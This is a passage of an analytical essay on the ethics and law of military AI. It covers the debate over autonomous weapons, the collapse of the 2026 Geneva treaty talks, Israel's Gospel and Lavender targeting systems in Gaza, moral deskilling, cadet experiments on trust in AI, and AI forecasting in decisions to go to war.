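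At a front line where 5,000 of the 10,000 people were combatants, the same system would flag 4,750 combatants and 250 civilians, so 95 per cent of the people it flagged would be lawful targets. In the first setting, it would have to misjudge fewer than 1 per cent of the civilians for even half of those it flagged to be combatants. Checking everyone there a second time would raise the share of combatants among those flagged to about 78 per cent if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. But software that has mistaken a farmer's rifle for a fighter's will probably do so again.

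The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, as Heller would say. A patrol that was right only 90 per cent of the time would suspect 90 combatants and 990 civilians, so the machine would do better even though five out of six people it flagged were civilians. IHL would not allow either of them to open fire on this basis alone, because attackers must do what they feasibly can to verify a target and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Doing at least as well as soldiers is therefore too weak a test unless both must also meet a minimum standard.

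Schwarz and Renic also argue that computer vision is much less robust than Heller supposes. They say that poor light, bad weather and changes of angle cause errors, and that violent actions are particularly hard to recognize because researchers have too few examples to train on. Their sources for this date from 2020 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to what an army could buy at the end of 2026. General-purpose models can now describe a photograph and suggest what the people in it are doing, without needing a special set of examples for each action. Heller's article is also out of date, since in 2023 he thought that a machine with common sense was probably decades away.

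Another of their points has held up better. They quote the defence scholar Paddy Walker, who warns that small differences between the training data and the battlefield can confound an autonomous weapon. An enemy will create such differences on purpose, through camouflage or by tampering with the data. Heller answers that no army can prepare its soldiers for everything either, and that machines can train without sleep and don't need exercises that reproduce the fear of death, which are impossible to create for human recruits. This is a good reply, but the simulated battle still has to resemble the real one in the ways that affect the machine, and its designers may not know what those are.

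### Which machine, and which soldier?

Each side accuses the other of comparing a real thing with an ideal one. Schwarz and Renic say that Heller compares real soldiers with a machine that does not exist. Citing the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does", they want people to judge autonomous weapons by how armies use them, with bad data, commercial shortcuts and constant pressure for speed. Heller says that they have an unexamined faith in human beings. He also denies that his argument needs a perfect machine. He says a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it proves that the weapon complies with IHL there at least as well as soldiers would. He expects weapons in the air and at sea to meet this standard fairly soon, but accepts that weapons for fighting in dense cities may never meet it.

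That is a more careful position than the one his critics attack, but it has a practical weakness. States review their own new weapons, usually in secret, so the government that wants the weapon would also judge whether it had met the burden of proof. Heller says that his view, unlike theirs, is at least falsifiable. But a prediction that machines will "one day" do better sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. Better evidence would compare the error rate of a particular weapon in particular surroundings with that of soldiers in the same surroundings. Lewis recommended in 2018 that states make comparisons of this kind. Neither Schwarz and Renic's essay nor Heller's answer contains one.

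### Fewer deaths or a duty

Heller asks his critics what they would say if the data showed machines doing better than people. Schwarz and Renic call this comparison unproductive in some places, and in others insist on making it with real machines. Heller says that if they reject the comparison, they must oppose autonomous weapons even when these would kill fewer civilians, and that if they are only predicting that machines will do worse, they should be ready to change their minds.

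Heyns (2017) said openly that he would bar full autonomy even if machines became better at targeting and saved many lives. Heller admits that he cannot refute this position, because it rests on a premise that people either share or do not, but he doubts that many critics would hold to it as the number of lives saved grew. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that such weapons cannot act for the right reasons, but allow that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection. Schwarz and Renic leave their own position unclear. They describe, apparently with approval, the view that the gap between human and machine understanding makes these weapons "intrinsically evil", though the naval example Renic gave in Vienna suggests otherwise.

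Heller's argument about mercy is less persuasive than his argument about numbers. He retells a Second World War story that Walzer discusses, in which British soldiers at Anzio saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now report where their trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant and adds that the German might have gone on to murder prisoners. But he might not have, and a policy of killing everyone who may lawfully be killed also does harm.

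Someone who cares about consequences can also oppose the weapons by comparing wars instead of individual attacks. Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection is that states will go to war more easily when machines replace their soldiers. He adds that more accurate weapons would also weaken public restraint, because Robert Johns and Graeme Davies found in experiments that Western publics support military action less as foreign civilian deaths rise. If a weapon halved the civilian deaths in every war but governments fought twice as many wars of the same size, it would save no civilians. Heller responds that the objection applies equally to precision missiles and high-altitude bombing, and that a ban would put the soldiers of a country defending itself in unnecessary danger. Both points are right, but they show only that the problem is older than autonomous weapons and that solving it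 with a ban would put some soldiers at greater risk.

Heller says that if killing were ethical only when the killer risked his life, almost all killing in modern war would be wrong. Schwarz and Renic answer that few if any critics believe each killer must risk his life. Renic does not, since in his book he looks for risk in the force as a whole. An army of machines whose owners faced no danger anywhere would fail his test, however accurately it fired.

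### Regulation after Geneva

Any treaty will have to hold up as the technology improves. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that a ban based on the state of the technology at the time would run into trouble later. Better AI could plausibly stop a weapon from mistaking a sickle for a rifle, help it see through rain and perhaps even let it interpret a mother's alarm. It would not correct an unjust target category, make governments slower to go to war or answer Heyns's objection. It could make human supervision worse, because people check a machine less carefully the more reliable it has proved. Even ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* concedes that the law cannot demand perfection from machines when people cannot achieve it, and that a complete ban does not obviously follow from technical limits.

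Heller wants states to certify each weapon for each kind of use, and says he will join the campaign for a ban if machines never become good enough. Schwarz and Renic write that machines must not take over the human decision to identify specific targets. They do not propose a treaty text, but both belong to ICRAC, whose conditions for human control would rule out most unsupervised attacks on people. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign, asked governments in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) to begin negotiating a legal instrument that November.

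The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group worked on elements of a possible instrument, and it adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to ThePrint, the draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Heller could read that as allowing certification before a mission, while his critics would want a person to exercise judgment during the attack. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and 156 backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly that year.

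The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report, says that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for negotiations on a treaty within a year. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, also lists the United States and Israel as opponents. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, and it may carry no legal obligations. Meanwhile, governments will keep reviewing their own weapons under existing law. That is fairly close to what Heller proposes, except that no government has to publish how its machines compare with its soldiers.

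## AI targeting in Gaza, moral deskilling and decisions to go to war

The Geneva talks concern weapons that attack without a human decision. The war in Gaza drew attention to decision-support systems, which leave that decision to people but can give them far more targets than they could find on their own. Renic and Schwarz think their argument about systematic killing also applies to these systems.

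### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported on two such systems. The Gospel, described in November 2023, proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, dozens of them in a day. Lavender, described in April 2024, marks people as targets. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war, according to Common Dreams. He reported that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to Democracy Now! Another program, "Where's Daddy?", helped the army strike these people when they were at home with their families.

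Abraham's sources said that early in the war officers could adopt the list without asking why the software had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence. One said that humans often served as a "rubber stamp". In the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), this officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one person could have approved a list of 37,000 people in about 206 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) puts the reported error rate at 10 per cent. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the list would not have belonged there, and the officer's check would have removed only the women among them.

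The Israeli military answers that the software only advises. Its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions, according to a statement quoted in The Conversation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what vetting follows the software's initial screening. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and cite one source, so the question remains open. If they are right, whoever decided how uncertain an identification could be bears more responsibility than a hurried analyst.

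The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and uses computer vision and other data to identify targets. Schwarz and Renic's figures work out to 45 seconds for each Maven approval, more than twice the time the Israeli officer described. Kahn and colleagues write that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. They add that American commanders reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, where it helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time. The approval time does not measure all the scrutiny a target receives, because other people may have examined it earlier, though a staff of 20 has far fewer people to do so than a staff of 2,000.

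Michael Schmitt (2024), a specialist in the law of war, examines these systems from a legal perspective in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict*. IHL does not forbid software that suggests targets, but the people who approve an attack must still verify the target and treat it as civilian if in doubt. An independent examination of the kind the Israeli military describes could satisfy those duties, but just confirming that a target is male could not. The legality of a particular strike therefore depends largely on what the analysts did, which is disputed.

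### Policy or software?

Renic and Schwarz published *Inhuman-in-the-loop* in December 2023, before the Lavender report. They acknowledge that the Gospel is not an autonomous weapon, since operators, lawyers and others decide whether to attack, but they call any comfort in this "misplaced". They again doubt that hurried operators can understand such software, and add that frequent updates may change its accuracy and that people short of time tend to prefer acting to not acting. They argue that a commitment to restraint protects civilians, and that a human being who lacks it is no safeguard. They also say that such systems exist to expand the supply of targets rather than to refine it.

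Yet Renic and Schwarz also say that Israel had explicitly renounced a more restrictive approach to targeting. If so, the army might have killed on a similar scale with older methods, and the Gospel would be a poor test of how software affects restraint. Israel's record gives some reason to think policy mattered more. Its military called the eleven-day conflict of 2021 "the world's first AI war", and about 260 Palestinians died in it. By the time they wrote, about ten weeks into the later war, over 18,000 had died. The comparison is rough, because Israel sent no ground army into Gaza in 2021, but Israel used AI targeting in both wars and the daily death toll was more than ten times higher in the second.

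The software may still have mattered a great deal. Even under permissive rules, an air force needs identified targets, and analysts working by hand eventually run out of them. A system that proposes dozens of buildings a day removes that limit. Most plausibly, commanders decided how much harm to accept, and the software let them act on that decision much more often. Measuring the software's effect would require knowing how many targets the analysts would have found without it and how many of its proposals they rejected.

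Renic and Schwarz anticipate part of this objection. They write that restoring restraint would not remove the problems inherent in AI targeting, and that such systems "will forever make difficult" morally and legally restrained violence. The evidence from Gaza cannot support so general a claim. A commander could order an army to use the same software to find targets faster and spend the time saved on checking them. Renic and Schwarz have good reason to doubt that armies will do this, since speed is a large part of the software's appeal.

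### Who loses the skill?

Work of this kind may also cause moral deskilling in the people who do it, the decay of moral judgement when machines take over the practice that builds it. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, has given an example of such judgement. In 2004 villagers near the Afghan border with Pakistan spotted his sniper team, and soon a girl of five or six approached the team with some goats, scouting for the Taliban. Scharre thinks she was a lawful target, but nobody on the team raised the possibility of shooting her.

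The idea of moral deskilling comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Sociologists had spoken of deskilling when automated tools made machinists' craft redundant, and Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, extended the term to soldiers' ethics. She follows Aristotle in holding that people become honest or courageous by repeatedly acting that way, at first under the guidance of someone who already does. Besides good intentions, they need to learn what a situation requires. If machines take over the situations in which soldiers learn this, fewer soldiers will acquire the skill, and having them supervise the machines will not replace that practice. Vallor adds that computers have made many jobs more skilled, so whether a given technology causes deskilling is an empirical question.

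Before she wrote with Renic, Schwarz suggested another route to moral deskilling in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*. She draws on Günther Anders, who thought modern people were ashamed of being less perfect than their products, and argues that soldiers who work closely with AI come to reason about ethics by its standards of speed and optimization. Vallor's concern is that soldiers get too little practice in moral judgment, but on Schwarz's account they may get plenty of practice in the wrong kind of reasoning. *Crimes of Dispassion* refers to eroded moral agency, and Renic treats deskilling as a concern raised by others. His 2024 abstract for the British International Studies Association, *Tragic Reflection, Political Wisdom, and the Future of Algorithmic War*, mentions the deskilling of operators and policymakers, then turns to a "potentially deeper challenge": military and political institutions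 that adopt AI uncritically and come to value data over political wisdom.

Sigurd Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, takes a similar position. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) doubts that soldiers learn right and wrong mainly from war. If they did, civilians would have no standing to judge an army, and most soldiers would see too little combat to develop any military virtue. Vallor's own example is Hugh Thompson, the pilot who intervened at My Lai. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a disciplined family that denounced the racism around it, in the Boy Scouts and in the Episcopal church. This is a good answer to the claim that people can acquire such judgement only in war, but a weaker one to the worry that they may lose it after years of approving lists.

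Hovd thinks institutions are more likely to lose the skill. He compares an army to a basketball team after the rules change. The players are as able as before, but their abilities no longer fit the game. Drones made air strikes less expensive and reduced the training and political risk involved, so the United States could carry out many more of them. American officials defended the technology as no different in principle from older aircraft. Hovd replies that this ignored scale, including the effect on a population of living under constant surveillance by armed aircraft. An operator sees one strike at a time, so Hovd expects the failure to occur mainly among the leaders responsible for the whole campaign. His account fits the Gospel well, since each proposed building might look defensible to the analyst who reviewed it even if the total did not.

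In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), Gökhan Güneysu of Anadolu University combines Renic and Schwarz's use of Kelman with Vallor's theory of moral deskilling, and locates the loss of moral skill in the individual soldier. Güneysu argues that soldiers come to trust a machine that keeps succeeding as they would a seasoned veteran, and stop examining its proposals. New recruits then learn from these soldiers, so the standard falls across the whole profession. Güneysu believes that early signs of this have appeared in Gaza, where Israeli soldiers mocked the dead and one group filmed the demolition of a building as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter.

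Güneysu's evidence does not show that AI contributed to the dehumanization. Demolishing a building on the ground and filming it is different work from an analyst's review of Lavender's output, and he does not compare the same soldiers' behavior before and after the software arrived. He also blames rules of engagement and a military culture that predate the war, and he concedes that AI's contribution needs further research. His point about recruits is still worth testing, because it predicts a decline over years that no single scandal could reveal.

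### Two experiments with cadets

Experiments can at least test whether soldiers defer to a machine. One comes from the military ethics laboratory in Canberra that Baker directs and where Renic is associate director. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied "vision AI", software that labels people and objects on a screen. In 2024 they asked Australian officer cadets to imagine covering a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled gun. Each cadet decided whether to shoot in 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which somebody produced a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. Some clips had a correct label, some an incorrect one and some none. Fifty-four cadets saw clear footage, and another 27 saw darker, blurred footage.

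The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group, but the object the figure held did. In one series of clear clips, with a figure in military clothing and an incorrect label, the researchers' model gives about a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when he held a rifle and 32 per cent when he held an oddly shaped camera. Cadets would therefore usually have shot the man with the camera. The researchers also say that cadets tended to hesitate before firing, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The cadets remained confident even when they were wrong. This evidence counts against relying on unaided human judgement, and Heller could fairly cite it.

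The experiment is weaker evidence about trust in machines. Correct and incorrect labels appeared equally often, so a label was about as informative as a coin toss. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, which is a sensible response to such a system. But armies will field systems that are usually right, and earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people wrongly deferred to automation more often when it was consistently accurate. The sample was also small, and cadets who saw blurred footage were more likely to say that the labels had influenced them. The task differed from using Lavender, because nobody can verify a name on its list by looking at what a man is holding. Above all, a session of about 20 minutes cannot show whether years of such work would weaken anyone's judgement.

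Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from what they were told was an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the other group. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. The researchers suggest that military education helps people calibrate their trust.

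Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to take advice. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that people in uniform will approve whatever a computer proposes. Neither experiment reproduced a superior's demand for more targets, the pressure Abraham's sources described, and neither followed its participants long enough to test Vallor's theory. A proper test would give experienced analysts difficult cases without the software, before and after several years of using it.

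### Forecasting a war

In his recent work, Renic asks if AI should help leaders decide whether to go to war. In a 2024 article in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, he argued that the speed, inflexibility and false confidence of algorithmic advice would make unwise and immoral uses of force more likely. He develops this argument in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) through two principles. The first, from the just war tradition, is that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, because a hopeless war destroys lives for nothing. The second, from newer work on limited force, such as a single air strike or a special forces raid, is a presumption against attacks that are likely to escalate into full-scale war.

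Both principles call for estimates of probability, so they look well suited to AI, and Renic admits that people make these estimates badly. Governments have constantly overestimated their chances, and revenge, fear and frustration have led them into wars they could not win. Experts can also underestimate a country's chances, as many Russian and Western analysts did in February 2022 when they expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. A machine might do better because it feels no anger and is not part of an anxious circle of advisers.

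Renic's main objection is that "success" has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. If the meaning changes between wars, and even during one, past cases may be a poor guide. Data on will, morale and luck are also hard to collect, unlike data on troops, money and equipment.

This objection is weaker than Renic suggests. A government could ask for a separate forecast of each outcome, and defining those outcomes might force ministers to say what they want from the war. Morale and luck are just as hard for human analysts to measure, as the predictions about Kyiv showed. Renic also cites AI's tendency to invent facts, which may become less of a problem as the technology improves. As with Heller's soldiers and machines, the useful comparison is between forecasts made with and without AI, and Renic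 does not make it.

Renic is more persuasive about the questions that forecasts can lead people to neglect. In Vietnam, Americans relied so heavily on statistics that they gave too little attention to the country's history and the enemy's willingness to endure losses. Renic thinks no technology could have rescued that war, because the United States needed a less grandiose aim and more regard for the rights of the Vietnamese. In Libya in 2011, NATO's military victory over Muammar Gaddafi was never in doubt, and a good system would have predicted it. The country then disintegrated politically, and slave markets later appeared there. Renic holds that a war succeeds only if it leads to a just peace, and that what such a peace requires and how many lives it is worth are moral and political questions.

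An adviser could have asked a machine what would follow Gaddafi's fall, and the answer might have been a useful warning. Leaders can ask AI such broader questions, but Renic fears they won't, because a precise probability of victory looks like an answer to the whole problem. Vietnam makes this fear plausible, though it also shows that officials could make the same mistake with much simpler tools.

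He also warns of "action bias", an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, tend to dive when they might do better to stand still. Renic fears that fast interfaces will encourage the same habit in people deciding whether to use force. He cites the 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. It is quite distant, because the Israeli officer was working through a list in a war that had already begun, while a cabinet considering an invasion may have weeks and can hear from people who oppose it. The comparison is closer for limited strikes, which leaders sometimes have to decide on within hours.

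Renic expects governments to adopt these systems anyway and makes three recommendations. Governments should leave time for political, legal and moral argument, even when the software could produce a recommendation at once. They should test where in the decision process people lose the ability, or the inclination, to overrule the system. And they should accept that war has dilemmas no algorithm will solve. Governments could put the first two into practice, for instance by requiring a written case against force before ministers see a recommended option. The third is a change of attitude, which Renic calls a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight is limited and that good intentions can end in disaster.

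Leaders can abuse that attitude. In *The Tragedy Trap*, Pelopidas and Renic (2024) argue that politicians describe outcomes they foresaw and could have prevented as tragic. In 1964 the American secretary of defense estimated that 400 strategic nuclear weapons would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union, yet three years later the United States had 31,000 nuclear weapons. Some scholars still treat the arms race as an unavoidable result of great-power politics. Pelopidas and Renic think this excuses the people who ordered the weapons.

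They make the same complaint about Obama's drone war. Three days after he took office, two strikes he had authorized missed their intended targets and killed 14 people, some of them civilians. He still expanded the programme, and his administration counted all military-age men killed in a strike as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. Renic and Schwarz had used his remark that the machinery "started becoming too easy" to show how a system of killing lowers standards. Pelopidas and Renic treat it as an example of the tragic language that hides such choices. The two uses are compatible, since a technology can tempt leaders without compelling them, but the later article puts much more of the blame on the president.

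It also contains some of the better evidence on whether policy or technology does the harm. According to Pelopidas and Renic, Obama's stricter 2013 rules lowered the risk to civilians and Donald Trump's decision to relax them raised it again, though the drones changed little. If rules mattered that much for drones, they probably matter a lot for targeting software too. A government that blamed the Gospel for deaths in Gaza, or blamed a forecast for a disastrous invasion, would be using the excuse that Pelopidas and Renic describe.
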